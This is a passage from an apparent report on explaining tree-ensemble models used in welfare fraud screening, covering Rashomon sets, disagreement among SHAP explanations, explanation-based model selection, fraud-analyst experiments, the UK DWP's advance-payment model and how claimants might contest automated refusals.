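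Studies with images are no more encouraging. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to compare two models for detecting trains and buses. One model had been trained on deliberately mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants chose correctly 67.8 percent of the time without explanations. With different kinds of highlighting on the images, that figure ranged from 48.9 to 80.0 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even highlighting designed to reveal the correct choice produced no significant gain. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits.

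In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to identify the most accurate of three image classifiers that made the same decisions on five pictures. The researchers had selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. The study is therefore a fair test of whether people can read an explanation, but it cannot show that models with more reasonable explanations are generally more accurate.

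None of these experiments involved officials choosing among models of administrative records. They suggest that people can sometimes spot a serious defect in a model when they already know what a wrong reason looks like. They give little support for choosing between tree ensembles that perform about equally well by how sensible their explanations seem.

### Many good models for the same data

Researchers call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

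R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, for example all random forests of a certain size. L measures a model's error on a case Z, and E is the average over the population. The reference model f_ref is usually the best one found, and ε is the extra error the agency will tolerate. The agency has to estimate the errors from a sample, so a sensible tolerance reflects the margin of error in those estimates.

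Models in the set can use different information and still make the same predictions. Suppose that in 50 of 100 past cases the person missed an appointment and left a letter unanswered, and in the other 50 the person did neither. Forty of the first 50 cases were irregular, as were ten of the others. One rule flags everyone who missed an appointment, and another flags everyone who left a letter unanswered. Both rules flag the same people and are wrong about the same 20 cases.

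For a person with both facts, interventional SHAP attributes everything to the appointment under the first rule and everything to the letter under the second. Each explanation is faithful to its rule. The past cases give no basis for preferring either rule, but the choice will affect the next person who misses an appointment and answers the letter. An official who chooses the appointment rule because it sounds fairer is making a policy decision. That decision may be reasonable, but it would be a mistake to present it as a finding that appointments are what matters.

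### Same decision, different reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 study by Thackshanaramana B, measured how often this happens on 24 datasets. For each dataset, the study trained three boosted models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, which is a linear model. It then compared the SHAP rankings for each of the ten pairs of models, using only the people for whom all five models predicted the same outcome, on average 68.3 percent of those tested. In 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study treats as substantial disagreement.

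Most of this disagreement was between tree ensembles and the linear model, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.415. The study reports substantial disagreement in 55.6 percent of these pairs. If that rate applies to the full set of comparisons, these pairs account for about 63 percent of all substantial disagreements, and the rate among pairs of tree ensembles is about 22 percent. In a smaller experiment in the same study, the rate for tree ensembles was 10 percent. Boosted models' rankings correlated more closely with one another (0.71 to 0.73) than with those of random forests (0.59 to 0.61). An agency choosing only among tree ensembles should therefore expect less disagreement than the overall figure suggests, but still enough to change the reasons in many letters.

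In 76.8 percent of the comparisons, at least one of the top three variables was different. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression classified income identically, but XGBoost's main variables were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who read only the XGBoost explanations might not think to test for an effect of sex.

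"Same predictions" in this study means the same labels, not the same scores. If the threshold is 0.5, a person who gets a score of 0.95 from one model and 0.55 from another counts as a case of agreement. If both models have an average score of 0.44, that person's SHAP values must add up to 0.51 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. When the risk scores differ this much, the explanations may well differ too. Part of the 35.4 percent could therefore reflect different scores as well as different reasons for the same prediction.

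The study also used different calculation methods, TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and the sampling-based KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap could come from the software. When it applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, average agreement was only 0.078 higher between tree ensembles than between tree ensembles and the logistic regression. With SHAP the difference was 0.261. LIME fits a linear formula to every model, which may hide some real differences, so the true effect could lie between these two figures.

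The study also includes a proof that the gap between trees and linear models persists however much data there is, provided that some variables interact. Two steps in the proof are invalid. The first is that the SHAP values of any two tree models with the same predictions become identical as the data grow. The two rules about the appointment and the letter are a counterexample. They agree on every case like those in the data, however large the dataset, but SHAP values also depend on predictions for mixed records, where the rules differ. The second is that rank correlation changes smoothly with the attributions, but a tiny change in the attributions can reverse the order of two that are nearly equal.

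The other weak step is the argument for a limit on the correlation between a tree model and a linear one. The argument is that the two models must rank variables differently because an interaction can make a variable's attribution positive in one model and negative in the other. But a reversed sign does not necessarily change the ranking. For example, the attributions 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 have the same order as 0.30, 0.20 and −0.01.

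An additional experiment on 20 datasets probably does not support the theory. XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost draws no random samples under its default settings, so the experiment probably compared identical models. The measured disagreement between different models is still useful evidence without the proof. It does not establish that the type of model is the main cause, because two rules of the same type can disagree completely when their variables carry the same information.

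### The risk of choosing a model for its explanation

If models that perform about equally well can have different explanations, someone can choose a model because its explanation is convenient. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, compare this to running many statistical analyses and publishing only the one with the desired result. The practice is deceptive because it leaves out the alternatives, even if every choice along the way is defensible and the explanation is entirely faithful to the chosen model.

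Choosing a model by its explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose officials keep rejecting models because language is among the main reasons given for their decisions, until the analysts produce one where it isn't. The officials may believe they have removed a bias, when they may only have found a model that spreads the same influence over more variables. Sharma and colleagues present no known case of an organisation doing this, but software that trains and compares models automatically has made it much easier.

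In their experiments, the most important variable was much easier to displace in some datasets than in others. They started with a random forest on each of 23 datasets and looked at other models with higher accuracy. For about a third of the datasets, the forest's most important variable stayed in the top three in every more accurate model they found. For a similar share, it dropped out of the top three in almost every one. The difference depends on how much the variables overlap. If several carry the same information, a model can rely on any of them without losing accuracy, but it has no such freedom if all the variables are independent. Rotterdam's twenty or so measures of language would have given a model plenty of room to substitute one for another.

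Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for this exposure and apply it to two automatic training packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each package, they collect the models that perform almost as well as the best one, then find the variable that appears most consistently among the models' k most important ones:

exposure = 1 − max_f (near-equal models with variable f in their top k) / (all near-equal models)

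If the most consistent variable is in the top three of 40 percent of the models, the exposure is 0.6. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's exposure was close to zero on most datasets, while H2O's was higher and more variable. The gap persisted at wider tolerances.

The comparison between the packages is weaker than it appears. Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they calculated importance differently for the two packages. They acknowledge that either difference could explain part of the result. An agency should not choose AutoGluon on this evidence alone.

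The score can also miss room for manipulation because it depends on a single variable. Suppose ten near-equal models all have age in their top three, but only five have language there. The exposure is zero, which under the benchmark means there is no room for manipulation. Yet an analyst who wanted to keep language out of the top three could choose any of the other five models. Reporting the share of near-equal models that rely heavily on each sensitive variable or group of variables is more informative for a public body.

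Two safeguards make this kind of selection harder. Sharma and colleagues recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, in enough detail to cover the range of models and settings the software will try. The agency should also keep a record of every model it trained, including those it rejected, because a reviewer can't detect selective reporting from the chosen model alone.

A reviewer with access to the data can also independently train many reasonable models and plot how important a given variable is in each. If the importance the agency reported is at the extreme end of that distribution, the agency should explain why. An extreme figure isn't proof of manipulation, since the reviewer's models may not represent what a competent analyst would have tried. Another check is to compare the agency's code with its written description of how it prepared the data and trained the model.

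*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests a check for individual cases, in which the agency averages the rank correlations between the explanations from candidate models that reach the same decision. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2 percent of the time, compared with only 34.1 percent when the average was below 0.5. The study set and tested these thresholds on the same datasets, so they may work less well elsewhere. A low average suggests that another model with the same decision would have led to a different letter, but it does not make the chosen model's explanation false.

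### Importance across the whole set

Instead of explaining one model and hoping that it is typical, an analyst can describe how much all the good models rely on a variable. Fisher and colleagues start with a version of permutation importance called model reliance:

MR(f) = error of f after shuffling the variable / error of f before shuffling

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles its error. Model class reliance (MCR) is the range of these values over the Rashomon set:

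MCR(ε) = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] for all f in R(ε)

In the 100-case example, the appointment rule is wrong about 20 people. Shuffling the appointments breaks their link with the outcome and raises the rule's errors to 50 on average, so the rule's reliance on appointments is 50 / 20 = 2.5. The letter rule ignores appointments, so its reliance on them is 1. The range for appointments is therefore 1 to 2.5, and the range for letters is the same.

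If the minimum is 1, the agency can avoid using the variable without losing accuracy, so relying on it is hard to justify if it is sensitive. If the minimum is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable, and officials have to choose between using it and accepting lower accuracy. A single model's importance ranking does not show which of these situations applies.

Separate ranges can mislead when variables overlap, because they don't show whether a good model can do without both variables at once. In the example, both ranges start at 1 because a good rule can do without one fact or the other, but no good rule does without both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps the values for each model together, so that an analyst can see the trade-offs. The appointment rule is at (2.5, 1), the letter rule is at (1, 2.5), and a rule that requires both facts is at (1.75, 1.75).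 No rule with 20 errors is at (1, 1). Shuffling the two facts together gives each of these rules a reliance of 2.5, so the range for the pair is a single number.

The range can also help outsiders examine a secret model. Fisher and colleagues could not inspect COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but they had its scores for defendants in one Florida county. They estimated how much models in a broad class could rely on race and sex while still predicting those scores reasonably well. They concluded that race, sex and variables that might stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion holds only if at least one well-performing model in the class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check directly.

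### Calculating the range for random forests

Finding the minimum and maximum is difficult because nobody can list every good random forest. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, start with one trained forest and modify it. To find the highest reliance on a variable, such as missed appointments, their method works as follows:

1. At every question in every tree, check whether a question about missed appointments would divide the training cases in the same way. If so, use it instead.
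2. Group the trees that now give identical predictions for all the cases in the data.
3. Within each group, replace every tree with the one that relies most on missed appointments.
4. Shuffle the appointments and measure how much the new forest's error increases.

To find the lowest reliance, the method avoids missed appointments wherever another variable would do the same job, and then keeps the trees that rely on them least. The predictions for the data never change, so the new forests are exactly as accurate as the original. (Smith and colleagues measure reliance as the difference between the two errors instead of their ratio, so zero means no reliance.)

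The method is limited because it searches only for forests with the same predictions. The Rashomon set also includes forests that give some people different predictions but are almost as accurate overall, so the true range may be wider. The analyst also has to train the forest without drawing a new random sample of records for each tree, and record the alternative questions during training. An agency that already has an ordinary forest would have to train another one.

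Retraining ordinary forests many times, with new random seeds and settings, is a simpler way to estimate the range. NeurIPS's published review summary for *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020) upholds one reviewer's objection that the submission had not compared its speed with such alternatives, though three of the four reviewers recommended acceptance. Retraining can also be used for boosted models, which the paper's method does not cover. However, retraining may miss unusual but accurate models, so a variable that appears indispensable in every retrained model might still be avoidable.

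Software can list the whole set of good models when the models are single small decision trees. TreeFARMS, the program presented in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), does this and then calculates each variable's importance in every listed tree, so the minimum and maximum importance are exact for the data at hand. The paper also reports that many of the good trees are hard to find by sampling, which is a reason to be cautious about retraining.

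*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the importance ranking from the best 10,000 trees with rankings from fewer trees. On the "bank" dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the full ranking, so the two were closer to opposite than to identical. Using the best 100 trees raised the correlation to 0.64. With 100 trees, the correlation was at least 0.7 on 17 of the datasets, which suggests that a moderate number of good models often gives a similar ranking to a very large number. The trees had at most four levels, so large ensembles could need a different number.

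A range also does not show which values are typical. If reliance on age runs from 1 to 2.5, most of the good models might be close to 1 or close to 2.5. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) makes this point and finds that importance measures for a Rashomon set can change when the data change slightly. It proposes reporting a distribution of importance values instead. An agency could approximate this by drawing new samples of its records, training a set of good models on each and plotting the importance values from all of them. The plot would still leave out the influence of unrecorded variables. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) widens the bounds on importance to allow for such variables, and includes experiments with approximate sets of random forests.

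### A procedure, with three candidates

Explanations are more useful for finding possible defects in models than for choosing among them. Suppose a city has three candidate models for selecting welfare recipients to investigate: a random forest, P, and two boosted models, Q and R. It tests them on 2,000 randomly chosen recipients whose cases it has checked in full, and 420 of those cases were irregular. The city can investigate 10 percent of recipients, so each model selects the 200 people with the highest scores. All the figures here are invented.

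Before anyone sees a result, the city writes down how it will choose a model. It will count the irregular cases among the 200 people selected and treat differences within the 95 percent margin of error as a tie. It will then test whether each tied model relies on language or youth, two suspected defects, by changing those facts in every record and rescoring. A model fails if either change makes people more than 1.25 times as likely to be selected. This limit is a political judgement, so elected officials should set it and give their reasons.

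| | P (random forest) | Q (boosted) | R (boosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular cases among the 200 selected | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| Main variables in the global explanation | Time at address, missed appointments, age | Age, missed appointments, time at address | Missed appointments, unanswered letters, late forms |
| Chance of selection with weak Dutch, relative to strong Dutch | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Chance of selection at age 25, relative to age 45 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

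Q finds the most irregular cases, but its lead over P is well within the margin of error. P and Q select 140 of the same people, so the difference depends only on the other 60 that each selects. Eighteen of Q's 60 had irregular cases, compared with 14 of P's, a difference of four. The margin of error for that difference is about 1.96 × √(18 + 14), or 11 cases. R's differences from P and Q are also within the margin of error.

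Officials who judged the models by their explanations would probably choose R. All its main variables concern things that recipients did or failed to do, while P relies on time at address, which seems less relevant. But R relies on language more than the other models do. Its explanation doesn't show this because it ranks the twenty language measures separately, and none reaches the top three. The city chooses P because it passes both tests, which Q fails.

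The tests cover only the defects that somebody thought of. Before officials write the plan, they should read explanations from an earlier set of models, using separate data, and add a test for anything that worries them. If time at address looks suspicious, they can test whether it stands in for migration or homelessness. The candidates could also include a model simple enough to read directly. After the city chooses a model, it should check P on a fresh random sample, because it used the first sample to choose.

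The last step is to report the alternatives. Woźnica and colleagues use two existing measures that suit this purpose. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-equal model gives a different decision from the chosen model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the agency switched to one of the alternatives.

Suppose all three models have 110 selections in common. Then at least one of Q and R would leave out 90 of the 200 people P selects, and at least one would select another 105 people whom P leaves out. Ambiguity is therefore (90 + 105) / 2,000, or about 10 percent. If P and R have 130 selections in common, switching from P to R would change the decision for 70 people selected by P and 70 selected by R, or 7 percent of everyone. Switching to Q would change only 120 decisions, so the discrepancy is 7 percent.

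Q and R failed the city's tests, so the city could not properly have adopted them. To see how much P's explanations and selections depend on chance alone, the city should also retrain P about 100 times with new random seeds and new samples of the training data, and keep the versions that tie with P and pass the same tests. It can then publish the range of importance for each group of variables and record how often these versions select each person. A letter to someone P selected should still explain P, because the city applied that model. But if only 30 of the 100 versions would have selected that person, the caseworker should know this before visiting their home.

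The city must also decide beforehand what to do if no candidate passes. It could train new models without the variables that caused the failures, accept a less accurate model or select people at random. If it waits for the results and then raises the limit from 1.25 to 1.5, it is again choosing the model it wanted and justifying the choice afterwards.

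## Using explanations to review or contest a decision

An explanation might help caseworkers decide how to act on a model's scores, and help the people affected decide whether to object. Two experiments tested whether explanations help reviewers. Both involved the same three professionals, who check purchases for fraud at a large online retailer.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The retailer scores every purchase with a random forest. It automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with very high ones, and analysts decide most of the rest. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the analysts review 1,300 of these uncertain purchases in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase, such as the delivery address and payment history. In the second, they also saw the score. In the third,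 they also saw the six variables that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. These explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter is a simpler method that credits each variable with the changes in the average prediction along a record's path through the trees.

Half of these purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were right about 62 percent of the purchases when they saw only the details, but only about 51 percent when they also saw the score. Adding explanations restored most of the lost accuracy. The drop was significant only at the researchers' lenient 10 percent threshold (p = 0.08), and the recovery was not significant even at that threshold. Taken at face value, the results suggest that scores make human reviewers less accurate and that explanations reverse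 much of that loss.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a second experiment with the same analysts and the same model, on purchases the analysts had not seen, and reached a different conclusion. They restored the real fraud rate among these purchases, 15 percent, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added two placebo explanations, one showing randomly chosen variables and the other showing plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

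The table gives the results of both experiments. Loss is the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds per case, 2022 | Loss, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
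| With TreeSHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| With random variables | – | – | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant variables | – | – | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

In the second experiment, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, so explanations had no harm to offset. Adding explanations brought no measurable improvement, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds per case, respectively. The analysts made much the same decisions with placebo explanations as with genuine ones, which suggests that the content hardly mattered. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change made the score helpful instead of harmful. They suspect the fraud rate, since analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly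 when half the cases are fraudulent.

Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because someone who approved every purchase would have caught no fraud but still been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The loss measure therefore weights the two kinds of error differently. Blocking a genuine purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because it risks losing the sale and the customer, while letting a fraud through costs three times its value. The score mainly helped analysts avoid blocking genuine purchases, the less costly error, so it had little effect on the loss.

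The experiment is too small to show that explanations are harmless. Analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41 percent with genuine explanations. With about 75 frauds in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The order of the conditions was another weakness, because TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos came last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

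The analysts' opinions of the explanations had little to do with how well they decided. They reported being sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, the condition with the highest loss. They noticed that something was wrong with the placebos and rated the information in those conditions as worse than no explanation, but their decisions hardly changed. A public body that asks its caseworkers whether they like the explanations could therefore get favorable answers about a tool that doesn't improve their decisions.

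Agreement between reviewers can be just as misleading. In the first experiment, the analysts agreed with one another most when they had LIME's explanations. But those explanations drew on only 34 of the 111 variables, and one variable appeared in 90 percent of the explanations. The analysts may have agreed more because they saw nearly the same explanation each time.

Welfare caseworkers might benefit more than these analysts did. The analysts had about a minute per case and mostly looked at data the model had already used. A caseworker can ask for a bank statement or a tenancy agreement, and an explanation could show which one to ask for. To find out whether explanations help, an agency would have to compare caseworkers who see no score, the score alone, the score with its explanation, and the score with a placebo explanation. Without the score-only group, the agency couldn't separate the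 effect of the explanation from that of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without either. Nobody in that study saw the model's prediction alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

### Hiding the score from staff

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows its staff neither a score nor an explanation. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's official record, published in December 2025, the employee does not receive the risk rating or learn that the model made the referral.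 DWP also refers control cases, so a referral does not prove that the model rated the request as high-risk.

The record describes the model only as a supervised binary classifier, which could mean a random forest, a boosted model, a neural network or a simple regression. DWP withholds the architecture and details of the training data under the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't tell which explanation methods for tree ensembles would apply.

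DWP says it hides the score to reduce human bias. The experiments with fraud analysts give this only mixed support, since the score lowered their accuracy in one and improved it in the other. A better argument is that employees who saw a high score might decline a payment because of it. DWP's fairness assessment counts a referral as correct if the employee declines the payment, so the model would seem more accurate than it was. The next version would then learn from those decisions, because DWP trains the model on past outcomes.

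Hiding the score from employees makes their decisions a more independent check on the model, and in 2024–25 that check revealed problems. The model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals, but employees were no more likely to decline them. It also referred people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model, though it concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal.

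Nobody who deals with the claimant knows the reason for the referral, so an employee can't notice that it rests on an outdated entry or tell the claimant why it happened. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model, and someone whose request the employee approves has no refusal to appeal against. This gap matters little when the typical delay is one day, but it would matter much more in a system like Rotterdam's, where the investigation itself was a large part of the burden.

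The department can hide the score from the employee and still share the reasons with others. It could store an explanation when the model refers a case, then release it to the claimant, or to the official who hears an appeal, once the employee has recorded a decision. This would keep the first review independent. Fraudsters might learn something from these explanations, but probably less than from the full list of inputs, since each explanation would give only a few facts about their own case.

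Claimants may not even find out that the department uses such a model. A member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is compatible with its use of the Advances model if a check before payment does not count as an investigation, or if a request for an advance does not count as a claim. But most readers would probably conclude that no model was involved.

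The same answer listed Universal Credit case reviews among the department's controls without mentioning AI. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Neither this model nor the one for advances is known to be a tree ensemble.

### Four levels of contestability

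A claimant who receives an explanation still has to build a case from it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish contesting a decision, which means arguing that it was wrong, from recourse, which means accepting that it was right and working out what the person can change. They set out four levels of argument for contesting one, from strongest to weakest.

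| Level | What the person can show | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the facts | Evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true data do not warrant the decision | A wrong entry in the record, or conflicting results from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this person or a similar one | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
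| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this person or a similar one | A LIME coefficient that points the wrong way |

For the top two levels, let y be 1 if a recipient's case is irregular and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability of an irregularity among people with data x, and τ the threshold for action. The decision is normatively contestable if it differs from y. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision the threshold gives for p(x), which is 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise. An agency that uses a threshold accepts that it will sometimes be wrong about y, but it has no excuse for departing from its own threshold.

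To show why explanations reach only the bottom two levels, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Refusing only the smaller loan looks absurd, and if both requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could just as well be the approval, so the applicant can't use the discrepancy to prove that the refusal was wrong.

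LIME proves even less. For the same applicant, it gave the loan amount a positive coefficient, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely. A sufficiently faithful coefficient with the wrong sign shows that the model gets some nearby probability wrong, but the error may be too small to change any decision. In one of their constructed examples, the true probability is 0.6 and the model gives 0.8. LIME's coefficient has the wrong sign, yet with a threshold of 0.5 every decision in the neighbourhood is correct. They doubt that a counterfactual version of Shapley values could reliably show even that a nearby probability is wrong, because it depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

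### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that go further. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good versions of a model select a recipient and 70 do not. At least 30 percent of the versions must be wrong about this person, because 70 are wrong if the recipient should be selected and 30 are wrong if not.

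A 30-70 split among 100 versions of the model is a good reason to review the decision. It means that a version drawn at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about the recipient. This is not the probability that the actual decision was a mistake, because the figure is the same whether the agency's own model sided with the 30 or the 70. Agreement doesn't prove much either. If all 100 versions select the recipient, the lower bound is zero, but they may all have learned the same error from the same records. Rotterdam's training data could have produced such a shared error, because it was shaped by the city's past suspicions.

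A wrong entry in the record is more decisive. If the missed appointment never happened and the model reaches a different decision without it, the agency can defend the original decision only by casting doubt on its own model. Recipients therefore need to see the data the agency used and find out what the model would have decided with the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and present it as an alternative to standard explanations. But running the model on different data produces a counterfactual explanation. Explanations are therefore more useful than the paper's title suggests, because they can show which entry is worth checking.

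The strongest evidence comes from outside the model's data. A student flagged by software for cheating can produce dated drafts, and a benefits recipient who missed an appointment can produce a hospital letter. A challenge based on such evidence can succeed even if the model made no error, but an official has to weigh the evidence, usually without knowing how much it would have changed the score.

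The paper supports the use of such evidence with a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use more evidence. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but fails for the much lower thresholds common in investigations. Suppose an agency investigates anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of an irregularity, and 100 people each have a 5 percent chance. It investigates nobody and misses five cases. If new evidence narrows the five cases down to 40 of these people, each of the 40 has a 12.5 percent chance. The agency then investigates all 40, 35 of them needlessly, so mistakes rise from five to 35. The evidence may still be worth having, since a 10 percent threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. But giving the agency more data does not clearly give the individual a better chance, as the right to submit one's own evidence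 does.

### A lower bar for asking for a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) require an explanation to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the odd counterfactual about the loan could be useful, because it may well justify having someone check the refusal even though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

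The grounds for contesting a decision also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A decision can follow correctly from the data and still be unlawful because it depends on someone's sex. Then "you would not have been selected if you were a man" may be all the evidence a person needs to demand a review. The four levels are therefore an incomplete guide for public bodies.

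Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. An agency that varies only the facts people can change may never reveal discrimination, which usually concerns facts they can't. It could also choose harmless counterfactuals on purpose, which Huang and Grote, following earlier work, call explanation hacking. Checking one trait at a time can also miss discrimination, because an applicant might be rejected as a woman of colour even if changing only her sex or only her race would make no difference. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would take 1,023 counterfactuals.

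People may need outside knowledge to use even the right counterfactual. In an invented example, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, presumably because vegan diets can be low in iron. The pattern does not apply to him because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and in his case has to avoid too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps only if he, or someone advising him, knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals inefficient for plain data errors, and recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm that the records are correct.

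Their main proposal is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the subject. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. This comes close to what-if access, and it seems a better use of a public body's money than perfecting a single automatic explanation. But their analysis assumes that the model decides alone. In Rotterdam and at DWP, a person makes the final decision, so a claimant would also need to find out how that person used the referral. The caseworker who advises the claimant should not be the person who made the decision.

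### One refusal letter, five tests

Suppose the agency in the toy model uses it to refuse advance payments automatically to anyone who scores 0.5 or more. A woman who missed an appointment and recently moved scores 0.9, and receives this letter:

> We have refused your request for an advance payment because our system rated it as high risk. The main reason was your missed appointment (+0.28), followed by your recent change of address (+0.18).

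The letter contains the correct SHAP values, but it is only partly faithful because their order hides that the agency would have paid her without the move.

The letter is stable only as long as the agency keeps using one method, because the move could become the main reason under path-dependent SHAP. On the third test, the letter concerns her own case but gives no dates, so she can't compare the entries with her papers.

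It is also hard to understand, since "+0.28" has no scale and the letter doesn't mention the threshold. The agency should test the wording by asking real claimants what they think would have happened without the move. If anyone answers "still refused", they have misunderstood because the letter is poorly worded. Asking claimants whether they find the wording clear would repeat the mistake of trusting the fraud analysts' ratings.

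As a basis for contesting the decision, the letter is weak. She could dispute the appointment, but she has no way of knowing that this alone would reverse the refusal. A better version would be:

> A computer model refused your request for an advance payment. Our records show that you missed an appointment on 3 March and changed address on 20 February. The model refuses every request when both are on record. If either had been absent, it would have approved yours. If an entry is wrong, or you had a good reason for missing the appointment, please tell us. An official will then decide again and can overrule the model.

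This version gives the sufficient reason and both of the smallest changes, but no attributions. If the office had cancelled the appointment, correcting the record would reverse the refusal. If she was in hospital that day, the record is right, but she can offer evidence that was not in the model's data. The letter doesn't help her argue that a recent move should not count against anyone. For that she would need to know whether people who move have more irregularities, and whether moving is a proxy for something else, such as poverty.

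The agency can write such a letter because the toy model has only two variables. With hundreds of variables, the sufficient reason could be too long for a letter, and the agency would have to leave out the sentence about what always leads to a refusal. It could still truthfully tell her that it would have paid if not for the missed appointment, but she would no longer know the rule that decided her case.

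## Replacing the ensemble with a model that can be read directly

An agency can tell people the rule that decided their case only if the rule is short enough to state. One way to ensure this is to replace the tree ensemble with a model that people can read directly. The best-known case for doing so is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy for models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret.

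### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin first argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. For tables with meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as forests and boosted trees once the data are well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

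Rudin also cites a list of three rules that predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This comparison is weak evidence about tree ensembles, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Readable rules can also be objectionable, as this list treats young men differently from young women, although anyone who reads it can see the difference.

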